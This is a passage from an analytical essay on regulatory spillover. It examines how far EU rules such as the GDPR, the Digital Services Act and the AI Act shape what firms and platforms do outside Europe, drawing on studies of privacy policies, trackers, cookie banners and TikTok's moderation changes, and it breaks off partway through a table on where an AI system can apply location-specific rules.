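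Hate crimes against refugees fell too, by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The effect is small, but under the displacement view these crimes should have risen. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, argue that NetzDG disrupted the channels through which online hatred becomes violence. The law covered only what platforms hosted, so the decline in attacks is a benefit outside its domain, although other German laws already forbade the attacks. The result is little evidence about the most committed extremists, who could have moved to unmoderated channels even though attacks fell on average.

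### Firms that move and regulators that follow

Companies can displace conduct more deliberately than individuals. Through *regulatory arbitrage*, a firm moves an activity to a place with laxer rules while still serving customers in the stricter one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe this as a sequence of moves:

1. A government regulates conduct on its own territory.
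2. The firm complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity abroad.
3. The government tolerates the move or extends its law to conduct abroad, and the firm chooses again.

Google stopped at the second step with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and Europeans could search them although Google had scanned nothing in Europe. Microsoft's case went to the third step. After an American court ruled that the company did not have to turn over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

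How hard it is for a firm to move depends partly on its product. A carmaker can shift its factory, but its cars still have to pass through ports where officials can seize them. Digital services are much easier to supply from abroad. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare, partly because firms expect governments to follow them.

Suppose complying would cost a firm 30 and moving would cost 10. If the government later extends its law, the firm has to pay the 30 as well. With *q* as the probability of an extension, the expected cost of moving is

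*10 + 30q*

This is less than 30 only if *q* is below two-thirds. If moving cost 25, the firm would move only if *q* was below one-sixth. A believable threat to widen the domain therefore discourages firms from moving, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep an AI enforcer contained. Firms would have the strongest reason to move if the AI's domain could never grow, but if it could grow easily, outsiders would obey before it reached them.

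The places that receive displaced business may also encourage it to move. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gained jobs and exports, and left other EU countries with much of the cost. They see a similar opening in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train their models there.

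### When few places remain outside

Conduct is most likely to move when another venue serves the same purpose and is easy to reach, and when the people involved don't need an audience that stays behind. The lack of a good substitute can by itself prevent displacement. After Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell without a substantial rise in thefts of cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither vehicle gave thieves the same thrill as a motorcycle.

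The same reasoning predicts different results for different age limits. A teenager blocked by an age check on a pornography site can switch to a site that ignores the rule and find similar material, whether or not friends switch too. A ban on social media for under-16s is harder to escape alone, because another app is not much use until friends join it. A whole class moving together would not face that obstacle.

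Suppose an AI enforces a ban on dangerous biological research everywhere except in three small countries. Most researchers would find moving expensive, so less work would be displaced than if half the world were open to them. But the work that did move would be concentrated in those three countries. If 90 laboratories relocated, each country would receive 30 on average, perhaps more than its inspectors could handle. Voat had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The three countries could also charge for access, which would give them a reason to stay outside the AI's domain, but every other country would have a stronger reason to bring them in.

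The need for an audience would limit some kinds of displacement but not the most dangerous. Propagandists gain little from moving to a place that few people visit, but a group building a biological weapon needs no audience and may need only one laboratory. A 73% fall in posts is a considerable success for a platform, since each post does limited harm. The same fall in attempts to make a pandemic germ could still leave the world in great danger if the remaining attempts moved to the one place where the AI could not look, because the germ would spread from there.

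Even if the AI's territory covered the whole world, offenders could still change their timing or methods. Some might rush to finish a weapon before enforcement began. Others might turn to chemical weapons or cyberattacks if the AI's list of forbidden acts covered only biological weapons. A short list limits the AI's authority over people who intend no harm, but it leaves more substitutes for those who do.

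## Whether firms apply one privacy rule everywhere

A firm can often limit a rule's effect without relocating, by following it only for users inside the domain and treating everyone else as before. The Brussels effect depends on firms finding this separate treatment too expensive. Researchers have tested whether they do most thoroughly with the GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, because anyone can read a website's privacy policy and record which other companies' code the site loads.

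### The cost of treating users differently

Suppose an American website would lose €1.5 million a year, mostly in advertising revenue, by following the GDPR for its users outside the EU. If treating those users differently costs €1 million a year, the firm does so and saves €500,000. If it costs €2 million, the firm applies the European rules to everyone, although no law requires this and users outside the EU may not care. Frankenreiter calls the second outcome a cost-based California effect, after the common belief that California's emission limits led carmakers to build cleaner cars for the whole United States.

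With *n* foreign users, a loss of *ℓ* on each, and a separation cost of *S*, the firm applies one rule everywhere when

*S > nℓ*

The loss grows with the number of foreign users, but much of the separation cost is fixed, because a firm needs roughly the same system for recording where data came from whether it has a thousand users or a million. The table assumes a loss of €3 per foreign user.

| Foreign users | Loss under one rule | If separation costs €1 million | If separation costs €2 million |
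|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | €0.6 million | One rule | One rule |
| 500,000 | €1.5 million | Separate treatment | One rule |
| 2,000,000 | €6 million | Separate treatment | Separate treatment |

The theory therefore predicts that small firms will use one rule and large firms will treat EU and non-EU users separately. It also predicts that, among firms of equal size, those with a larger share of their users in the EU will be more likely to use one rule, since they have fewer users elsewhere to lose money on.

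AI could change the result by making separation cheaper. If the cost falls from €2 million to €500,000, the firm with 500,000 foreign users starts to separate, and those users lose the European protection they had. Ordinary software has already made separation somewhat cheaper. Consent-management companies sell code that identifies a visitor's country and determines whether to show a cookie banner, the notice that asks for permission to track. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) recorded a request to the location service of one such company, OneTrust, in 990 of 4,200 visits to popular sites.

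Software also writes privacy policies. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) studied Swiss websites around a 2023 change in Swiss privacy law and found that 18% of local sites named a policy generator. Those sites' policies scored up to 15 percentage points higher on compliance than policies without one. This suggests that even a small firm can now get a policy fitted to local law without paying much for a lawyer, though the comparison does not show that the generators caused the difference.

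AI might also make compliance cheaper, for example by answering users' requests to delete their data. If the cost of separation fell from €2 million to €1 million while the loss under one rule fell from €1.5 million to €900,000, the firm would keep one rule. But AI does little to restore the advertising revenue a firm gives up when it stops tracking people, so cheaper software will probably favour separation in most cases.

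### One text, different rights

The evidence from privacy policies seems to favour the Brussels effect. For *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) hand-coded the policies that firms showed to users in the United States and in the EU. Of the 177 firms, 75% used the same policy for both. In NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview about the study, Marotta-Wurgler says firms were more likely to extend terms to Americans when those terms were cheaper to honour, as the cost theory predicts.

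A firm's physical presence in the EU was the best predictor of spillover. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. Since the GDPR can cover a European office's activities wherever the users are, some of these firms may also have thought it already covered their users outside the EU.

A shared policy can still give users different rights. Pinterest's American policy in 2018 listed the right to see, correct or delete one's data, but introduced the list with "If you're an EEA user" (the European Economic Area is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A German could therefore have rights under the policy that an American reading the same text did not. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed all dismissed the idea that firms with such clauses would quietly extend the rights to other users.

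He collected the policies of 693 websites every week from late 2017 to October 2019. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, American sites added an average of almost 20% new text, far more than at any other time. But 37% of the American sites added nothing between April and July 2018. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites three days before the law took effect and did not change its American one. Among 67 services with separate American and European policies, 33 added noticeably more new text to the European one.

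To find out who had gained rights, he scored the privacy policies of 150 American sites in October 2018 against nine GDPR requirements. On average, the sites met 2.98 of the nine for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-two sites met at least five requirements for Europeans, but only ten did so for Americans.

His main finding, that most American services treat the two groups differently, holds for the sites that had strengthened their policies but not for the whole sample, where 58 of the 150 sites favoured Europeans and 92 treated both groups alike. Only ten sites met five or more requirements for Americans, so at least 82 of those 92 met four or fewer for both groups. Equal treatment usually meant that neither group had most of the European protections, so counting firms that apply one policy to everyone can greatly overstate how far the GDPR has spread.

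A firm's practice can also differ from its policy. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, it was on by default for many Americans.

### Why some firms chose one standard

Some American firms extended European rights to everyone, and the largest were the most likely to do so. Frankenreiter tested the cost theory's predictions on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. In his model, a typical shopping site with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of treating Americans and Europeans alike, which rose to 40% for a similar site with 113 million visits. The theory predicts that larger sites would be less likely to treat them alike. The share of a site's visitors who came from the EU made no significant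 difference.

Dating and adult sites stood out, with a predicted chance of 81% even at the lower level of traffic. Their customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, and there is no clear reason why separating European and American users would cost these sites more than it costs a shop. The biggest companies may also have had a political motive, because by giving Americans European rights voluntarily, they could argue that the United States did not need its own privacy law.

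Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their evidence consistent with the cost theory, so the two studies disagree about both firms' motives and how much the terms spread. Their finding that the cheapest terms spread most doesn't establish the motive, because a firm that wanted a good reputation would also start with the cheapest promises. Firm size is a better test of motive, though the sample was small, at 70 sites, and all of them were popular.

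A firm's motive for applying one privacy rule everywhere affects how long it does so. If the aim is to save money, the firm will adopt separate rules once they become cheap enough to run, and if the aim is to please customers or legislators, it will stop when doing so no longer benefits it. Airbnb's policy of April 2018 let any user ask the company to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

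### Code that every visitor loads

A firm can easily set different privacy rules for different users in its policy, since one clause is enough. Doing the same in a website's code can be harder. Most sites load material from other companies, such as advertising networks and visitor-counting services, and each connection can pass on information about the visitor. A firm that removes the code for one of these connections removes it for everyone, unless it maintains a second version of the site for some visitors.

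Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed these connections on more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They sorted the sites by the location of the firm and of its audience. The GDPR does not apply when both are outside the EU, so any effect on those sites is spillover.

Sites in that last group also cut their connections to other companies. Across the whole sample, the drop was larger on less popular sites and for companies that said they collected personal data. The number of connections fell as soon as the law took effect, then grew at its earlier pace. But the use of cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a returning visitor, stayed lower for the rest of the period.

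This is the strongest evidence of spillover from the GDPR. Cost is a plausible cause, because a small site has the least to gain from maintaining two versions. Another is uncertainty about whether the law applied. In 2018 it was not settled when a foreign site counted as targeting Europeans. The maximum fine had also risen, from between €12,000 and €600,000 depending on the country to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A site owner in Ohio might therefore have removed a tracker as a precaution.

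Because sites everywhere might have reacted to the law, the study had no comparison group that was certain to be unaffected. Other changes in web advertising that spring could therefore account for part of the drop.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those that were not. Tracking increased in both groups, but less among publishers subject to the GDPR. These publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each than they would have had without the law, a reduction of 14.79%.

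If the outside publishers also cut back because of the GDPR, this comparison understates the law's effect. The comparison cannot show whether they did, but the gap between the groups suggests that they cut back less than the publishers the law covered.

Research on website visits also leaves open whether firms apply one privacy rule everywhere. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, analysed traffic to 6,387 sites in 13 countries. They estimated that the law reduced weekly visits by 4.88% after three months and by 10.02% after 18 months, compared with non-EU users on non-EU sites. This suggests that the law affected the comparison group less than everyone else, but it may still have affected that group. Visits are also an indirect measure of what firms did, since they depend on how users felt about the banners and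 how well sites could advertise for new readers.

### The same sites seen from ten countries

The most direct way to see whether firms treat regions differently is to open the same site from different places. In January 2025, Yu and colleagues visited 525 of the world's most popular .com sites from servers in ten countries. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany or Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from the other eight countries. The lowest average was 4.2, in Germany, and the highest was 11.7, in California.

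The software clicked on nothing. In the EU, ignoring a banner counts as refusing, while in California a site may track visitors until they object. Real users often click "accept". Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, measured both situations on 743 sites from eight locations:

| Average tracking domains per site | France | Ohio | France compared with Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor clicks nothing | 9.3 | 48.5 | 81% fewer |
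| Visitor accepts everything | 33.9 | 56.2 | 40% fewer |

The totals are higher than in the ten-country study because the two teams used different tracker lists and counting methods. Even after accepting, the French visitor encountered fewer trackers. The visitor's location made much more difference than the location of the site's servers, so firms seem to divide users by location.

Banners have spread further than the limits on tracking they are supposed to bring. In the ten-country study, 119 of the 420 sites, or 28%, showed a banner in every country. Another 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law has a moderate Brussels effect but acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe without doing much for anyone else.

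South Korea provides limited evidence that European law is part of the reason sites show consent banners outside Europe. Korean law requires consent before tracking, but only 1.8% of the popular Korean sites had a banner. Among the global sites, the share with banners was between 37% and 46% in every country outside the EU, including Korea. Local law can hardly explain that difference, but global companies may be responding to laws in California or Brazil as well as Europe.

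A banner may reduce tracking less abroad than it does in Europe. On 36 of the sites, the researchers found that ignoring the banner rather than accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California. Some Americans therefore see a European-looking banner, but most of the trackers run even if they ignore it.

### How the findings fit together

These results don't conflict, because a firm can follow some parts of the GDPR everywhere and others only in some places. It makes several separate choices, and some parts of its service are easier to divide by region than others.

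| Part of the service | How easily it divides | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in a privacy policy | Very easily, with one clause | 75% of firms used one policy, but 58 of 150 American sites gave Europeans more rights |
| Code built into the site | Less easily, since the firm needs two versions | Fewer connections to other companies, even on sites outside the law |
| Cookie banners | Easily, though showing one everywhere is also cheap | 28% of global sites showed one in all ten countries |
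| Trackers that wait for consent | Easily, once the site has software to hold them back | 50.5% fewer connections for visitors in the EU |

The studies also make different comparisons. Suppose a site loaded 12 trackers for everyone before the GDPR, and now loads 5 for Europeans and 10 for Americans. A study comparing American visits before and after the law would find two fewer trackers, which is spillover. A study comparing visits from Berlin and Los Angeles today would find half as many trackers in Berlin. Both findings would be correct, but the second study could not detect spillover because it has no record of the original 12. So a gap of 50.5% shows that firms treat users differently by region, but people outside Europe may still have benefited from the law.

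The samples also differ in size and popularity. A quarter of Frankenreiter's sites had fewer than about 22 million visits a month, which is still a very large audience by the standards of the 110,000 sites in Peukert and colleagues' sample. Perhaps small sites use one version because a second would cost too much, most large sites use separate versions, and a few of the very largest use one standard to protect their reputation. That would reconcile the cost theory with the finding that the largest sites were the most uniform, but nobody has tested it across the full range of sites.

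Time may also explain part of the difference. Peukert and colleagues' data ended in November 2018, when firms had new duties and little guidance about who was covered. By 2025, firms had years of guidance and software that could tell visitors apart. If uncertainty or a lack of tools caused much of the early spillover, that spillover should have faded since. Airbnb's retreat fits this, but it is one company, and none of these studies followed the same sites from 2018 to 2025.

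### How large the spillover is, and whether firms can contain it

Banners provide the strongest support for claim 2, that the effect outside the domain is large. About 310 of the 420 global sites showed a banner in Germany, and 119 of those, or 38%, also showed one in the nine other countries. The 38% is an upper limit on European influence, since most of those countries have their own notice rules. The evidence on rights gives the claim less support. American sites met 1.23 requirements for Americans and 2.98 for Europeans, and they must have met some of the 1.23 before the GDPR. For tracking, Peukert and colleagues found some spillover in 2018, but in 2025 visitors from outside the EU still met about twice as many trackers as Europeans on the same sites. Outside Europe, the GDPR seems to have affected what people see more than how sites handle their data.

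Claim 3, that no design or law can keep the effect small, fails in this setting. Many firms already limit the effect without being told to by European regulators, because doing so is profitable. YouTube had little reason to pay for better territorial data, but a website that tracks Americans more heavily than Germans gains from every user it correctly places outside the EU. Firms are likely to apply a rule only where it is required if the rule is expensive to follow and users elsewhere are profitable, but they have little reason to limit a rule that is cheap to follow.

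The cost comparison also limits how much a firm will give up by following a rule abroad. If separation costs €1 million a year, the firm won't accept a larger loss than that to avoid it. If AI cut the cost to €100,000, spillover driven by cost would continue only where the firm lost no more than €100,000 a year from it. The limit doesn't apply to foreign customers' losses, because the firm doesn't count them.

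A much stronger enforcer could reverse this trend by making mistakes about location expensive. Suppose separation costs €1 million, but the software mistakes 10,000 EU users for foreigners each year, and the firm is fined €100 for each error detected. If the enforcer detects 5% of the errors, the expected penalty is €50,000. Separation then costs €1.05 million, which is still less than the €1.5 million the firm would lose under one rule. If the enforcer detects 95%, the expected penalty is €950,000 and the total rises to €1.95 million, so the firm applies the rule to everyone.

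At present, firms do not seem to worry much about being punished if a policy meant for Americans somehow applied to a European. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that this worry led firms to give Americans GDPR terms. But today's regulators catch few such errors, and an AI that watched every connection would catch most of them. The AI could limit its spillover by excusing firms that had made a reasonable effort to learn where their users were. Some people inside the domain would then go unprotected, such as a German whose connection appeared to come from Ohio.

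## Whether platform and AI laws made for one market govern others

A website can switch off its trackers only for Europeans. Speech rules are harder to vary by place, and most large platforms write one set for the whole world. American and European politicians disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is changing those rules for Americans too.

Illegal content is defined by national law, and occasionally by other EU laws, rather than by the DSA itself, as the European Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament. But the DSA requires the largest platforms to look for "systemic risks" in their services, such as harm to elections or public debate, and to reduce them. The Commission can fine a platform that doesn't comply up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Lawful posts can create these risks, but the DSA doesn't list which lawful posts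 to restrict, so each platform has to work out which of its own rules to change.

### What TikTok changed

The most direct evidence of an effect abroad comes from *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an interim report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The committee had subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments. The staff published the report on February 3, the day before a hearing on the same subject, according to SpaceDaily. The report quotes internal documents about TikTok's Community Guidelines, which apply to users worldwide.

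TikTok revised its guidelines heavily in March 2023. That July, shortly before the Digital Services Act (DSA) became enforceable, it began revising them again, and an internal survey listed compliance with the DSA as the "primary motivation". A summary dated March 20, 2024 cited the company's legal team and described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with" the DSA. In public, TikTok (2024) presented the update as a clarification of its rules. The new guidelines took effect on May 17, 2024.

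TikTok restricted "marginalizing speech", which included coded statements that make unequal treatment seem normal. Other new categories covered misinformation that undermines public trust, and media shown out of context. The Republican staff call all this worldwide censorship of true information, which overstates the change, at least for marginalizing speech. TikTok made such posts ineligible for its For You feed, the main page where people discover videos. This is a lesser step than removing them, but it still takes away a creator's main way of reaching strangers. The guidelines TikTok (2024) published treat banned misinformation separately from material that is only ineligible for the feed.

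These papers are unusually good evidence of spillover. Researchers studying privacy policies and trackers had to infer firms' motives from timing or from which firms changed, whereas TikTok's staff recorded their reason while changing a worldwide rule. The papers are much less informative about the size of the spillover, because the passages in the report don't show how many American videos lost their place in the feed. They also link the update as a whole to the DSA, without matching each new rule to a legal duty. The DSA requires platforms to explain their removals clearly, so some of the rewriting may have been the clarification that TikTok announced.

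### Whether Europe required it

In an earlier staff report, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) claimed that European regulators use the DSA to make platforms change their rules worldwide. The 2026 report repeats the claim with more documents, but several of them don't fully support its conclusions.

| Document | What it records | What the Republican staff conclude |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's summary, March 2024 | Changes to worldwide rules, mainly to comply with the DSA | An EU law compelled TikTok to censor true information everywhere |
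| Notes of a Commission workshop, May 2025 | "Continuous review of community guidelines" as a best practice | The Commission told platforms to keep changing their global rules |
| Bing's risk assessment, August 2025 | Changes to its terms and moderation as possible ways to reduce risk | Bing may have changed its worldwide terms to comply |
| YouTube's reports, 2022 and 2024 | New limits on election and firearms content, "in line" with a European disinformation code | European initiatives were a driving factor |

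In the workshop example, the report's summary inserts "global" in brackets before "community guidelines", but a later chapter quotes the same phrase without it. The report also contains a competing explanation for the YouTube example, which is that YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, later admitted that the Biden administration had pressed it to remove similar content.

There is stronger evidence of general pressure on platforms. The EU's codes on disinformation and hate speech were officially voluntary. But when the Commission suggested a new working group on generative AI in 2023, Google staff wrote to each other that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining. In September 2024 a senior Commission official told platforms that refusing to join the disinformation code could count against them when the Commission assessed their compliance with the DSA. A platform could reasonably conclude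 that it had to tighten its rules, but this would not mean it had to tighten them outside the EU.

A few exchanges did concern American speech directly. In 2021 the Commission asked TikTok how it would handle false claims about the new American campaign to vaccinate children. In May 2024 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, asked to discuss TikTok's preparations for the American and European elections. That August Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned that "spillovers" of American speech into the EU could lead to measures against the platform.

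Breton used the word for harm arriving from outside, the reverse of an enforcer's influence on outsiders, but the first can lead to the second because an official who must keep a risk low in Europe has a reason to watch where it comes from. The Commission treated the letter as Breton's own initiative, and he resigned the next month. In the essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, sees his departure as an encouraging sign that the limit holds. The Republican staff reply that Jourová had been asking about the American election months before Breton wrote the letter.

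### The Commission, the Democrats and Keller

The Commission called the 2026 report "pure nonsense". Its spokesman, quoted in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* (Thomas, 2026), said that Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and reversed almost 30% of them thanks to the DSA. This is a fair answer to the charge that the law only ever removes speech, but not to the charge about Americans, because the figures cover only the EU.

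It also points out that the DSA gives users in the EU a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their posts. If a platform adopts a stricter rule worldwide because of the DSA, an American is subject to the rule but has no such right under the DSA. People outside the EU can therefore end up worse off than the people the law was written for, unless the platform chooses to extend the safeguards to them too.

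The House Judiciary Committee's Democrats had answered the first report in 2025 with *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It accepts that most global technology companies use one moderation policy, but denies that the DSA forces them to change it. It argues that a company can write a regional policy, so that a decision in Finland has no effect in the United States or Japan.

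The Democrats add that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative, to enforce their own terms, and that orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals. These figures show that European officials rarely demand the removal of particular posts, but not that the DSA has little influence. If a platform rewrites its terms to comply with the DSA, it will record later removals as decisions under its own terms, so removals under TikTok's updated terms would count towards the 99%.

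In September 2025, Keller made the most careful case that the DSA does not apply beyond the EU. The DSA limits its duties to services offered in the EU and states that the territorial reach of removal orders should not exceed what is strictly necessary. The Commission has explained that if a post is illegal in only one member state, a platform should generally remove it only there. A law that discourages France from removing posts in Poland is unlikely to require their removal in Texas. Keller argues that platforms typically apply a rule worldwide because of cost.

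She wrote before the TikTok papers became public. They don't change her account of the law, but they show that her account of the cause is incomplete. Cost explains why TikTok had one set of rules for the world, and the DSA explains why those rules changed when they did. Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam whom Thomas interviewed, says that platforms "choose to apply EU regulations to the US". That is true in the sense that TikTok could have paid for two sets of rules, and Bradford's theory predicts that platforms will make this choice.

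Platforms can also change their rules to appease a powerful government. Keller's example is Meta, which in January 2025 announced a shift towards speech rules that President Trump preferred. Worldwide rules can therefore move away from European law as well as towards it, depending on which government a company most wants to please.

People who dislike such a choice have little recourse in American courts. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), supporters of democracy in China who lived in the United States complained that Baidu, China's main search engine, had hidden their website at the Chinese government's request. The court held that Baidu had a constitutional right to set its own content policies, even if it used them to do what Beijing wanted.

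### Why automated moderation favours one set of rules

To enforce a rule with software, a platform has to define the forbidden category, label many examples, train a system on them and set the confidence score at which the system acts. It also has to test the results in each language and write matching instructions for the people who hear appeals. Adding a second version of the rule means repeating much of this work. A platform with 40 rules could have to maintain 80 versions if it separated Europe from the rest of the world, and 1,200 if 30 countries each had their own version of each rule.

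Hiding one known post is far simpler. Once a court or a lawyer has identified it, the platform attaches a list of countries to it and the software hides it there. This is why the same company can geoblock thousands of individual posts and still have a single worldwide definition of hate speech. An enforcer can limit its effects to one country more easily by ordering the removal of particular items than by imposing a general duty to reduce risk, because a general duty pushes firms to change their definitions, which are hard to vary by country.

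Automation also gives the written rules more influence. The House Judiciary Committee staff point out that people play a shrinking part in moderation, so a regulator who wants different results has to get the rules changed. An American moderator might ignore a definition that seemed meant for the EU, but software applies it wherever the company has enabled it.

The staff also argue that moderation rules "effectively must be" global, because platforms would otherwise have to know where each user was, people could get around the rules with VPNs, and separate teams for every country would cost too much. But platforms already estimate location well enough to geoblock, and VPNs are a serious problem only if the enforcer tolerates no evasion. Confining the DSA to the EU would take two sets of rules, one for the EU and one for everyone else, rather than a separate set for every country. The staff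 cite cookie banners as proof that the internet cannot be divided, yet many sites that show Americans a banner track them anyway.

The cost of running separate rules is a better explanation than impossibility, and it does not have to be high. Suppose a separate European version of the rules costs a platform €10 million a year, and the platform has 500 million users outside Europe. Using one rule worldwide saves money if it loses the platform less than two cents a year for each of those users. That loss can be large for rules on tracking, but it is probably tiny for rules on speech. When TikTok drops a video from the feed, it shows another and sells advertising beside that one. The creator bears nearly all the loss, and the platform has no reason to count it.

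A much more powerful AI enforcer might avoid this problem by moderating posts itself. If it could judge every post and hide the unlawful ones only from Europeans, platforms would not need to rewrite anything. Some spillover would remain, because a creator in Ohio with many German followers might drop a subject to avoid losing them. But most of the effect in the TikTok case arose because the enforcer relied on companies to interpret a broad duty and left them to choose the cheapest way to comply.

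### American copyright law abroad

American law also affects what people in other countries can see. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998, a platform can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly takes down material after the rights holder complains. Platforms often apply American law worldwide, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. For instance, Brazilian law can be more permissive of parodies. If an American studio complains about a Brazilian's parody and the platform deletes it everywhere, Brazilians lose a video that their own law may allow.

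Keller knows of no clear example of an American law that expressly orders platforms to remove material worldwide. She thinks companies comply everywhere partly because they suspect that an American court would, if asked, rule that copyright law binds American firms globally. This uncertainty about the law's reach is more serious than with the DSA, where the text and the Commission both limit the law to Europe. The United States also has more power over these companies, because their headquarters, executives and most valuable assets are there.

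Keller gives no figures for how much lawful foreign speech disappears this way, so we can't tell whether American copyright law or the DSA has the larger effect abroad. She suggests that American platforms historically spread American speech norms, but that Europe may now be the larger exporter of such norms.

### Who cites the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports on a July 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of public disclosures by 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based".

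The percentage sounds larger than the number behind it.

| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the analysis | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal framework for governing AI | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

About 96 companies, or 3% of the total, are therefore non-EU firms that cite the Act. Around 34 of them are American.

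The Act may cover many of these firms. Hajdari's article first says that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. The citations are concentrated among technology firms and others with strong ties to the European market, as one would expect if the firms were mostly describing their legal duties. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of an EU code of practice for AI, and the Foundation attributes this to their wish to keep access to the European market.

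A citation is also weak evidence of what a company does. The company might be listing relevant laws, or describing a policy that covers only European customers. Companies that cite the Act tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight, but large, well-advised companies would probably have both anyway. Measures that govern the actual use of AI are much less common. Only 12.4% of all companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do so. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

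The timing is another reason for caution, because the Foundation collected its data before the Act's high-risk rules applied. Hajdari says those rules become binding in August 2026, as the original Act provided, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, so that date may no longer hold. The analysis can show that companies were preparing for the Act, or wanted to look prepared, but it can't show how they treat customers outside Europe once compliance costs them money.

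### Why the AI Act may change less abroad

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* is the most detailed forecast and dates from 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Engler predicted that the Act's effect outside the EU would vary by product, depending on how easily a company could make separate versions for different markets.

He expected a strong effect on physical goods that contain AI, such as cars and medical devices, because a second production line is expensive. Even there, he thought foreign manufacturers and governments would influence the technical standards, so Europe would not set the rules alone. He also expected a strong effect on LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a network of users in many countries and would be hard to separate by region.

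A developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the EU AI Act in Europe and ignore most of it elsewhere. It might keep automatic logs everywhere, since the code for them already exists, and pay for human oversight only where the law requires it. If a multinational employer has some staff in Europe, the developer might make one compliant version for all the employer's offices or charge more for the European offices. Engler thought websites would probably tell visitors everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a line of text costs almost nothing.

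Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the market. A social network is valuable because other people are on it, so a few global companies dominate, and their changes reach everyone. Customers can switch between AI applications more easily, and companies can tailor them to each country. Crum adds that the Act is mostly about procedure. Developers of high-risk systems largely assess themselves, document their choices and justify them, while the detailed standards come later. Crum expects other governments to find that harder to copy than a clear prohibition. This too is a forecast, and Crum says it is too early to test.

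Legislatures outside the EU have so far copied little of its AI Act, according to an article by Anda Bologa for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Peru had passed laws that resemble the EU's, while similar bills in Canada and Brazil had stalled. South Korea adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency in 2024 but left out its heavy pre-launch checks, and set a maximum fine of about €21,000, compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. Bologa surveys imitation by governments, which can stay low even if companies change a great deal. That could happen, she notes, if a few very large developers find it cheaper to build everything to EU specifications, because their suppliers will then have to meet those specifications too, wherever they are.

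That is most likely for general-purpose models, the large systems on which other companies build their products. The Act requires their developers to publish technical information, and to test the most powerful models for serious risks and reduce any they find. A developer can sell different hiring tools in Paris and Ohio, but it usually trains the underlying model only once. If it makes that model safer to satisfy the EU, customers in Ohio get the safer model too, unless the developer finds it worthwhile to add the protection after training, for Europe only.

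## Whether an AI model can apply different rules in different places

A company that trains one model for the whole world can still treat users in Paris and Ohio differently afterwards. How easily it can confine a rule to one place depends mainly on which part of the system contains the rule.

### Four places to put a rule

Italy bans publishing opinion polls in the 15 days before an election. If it applied the ban to chatbots, a company could comply at any of four layers, listed here from shallowest to deepest.

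| Layer | What the company does | Who loses access to the polls |
|---|---|---|
| Access policy | Closes the chatbot to Italian connections for 15 days | People in Italy, who also lose everything else it offers |
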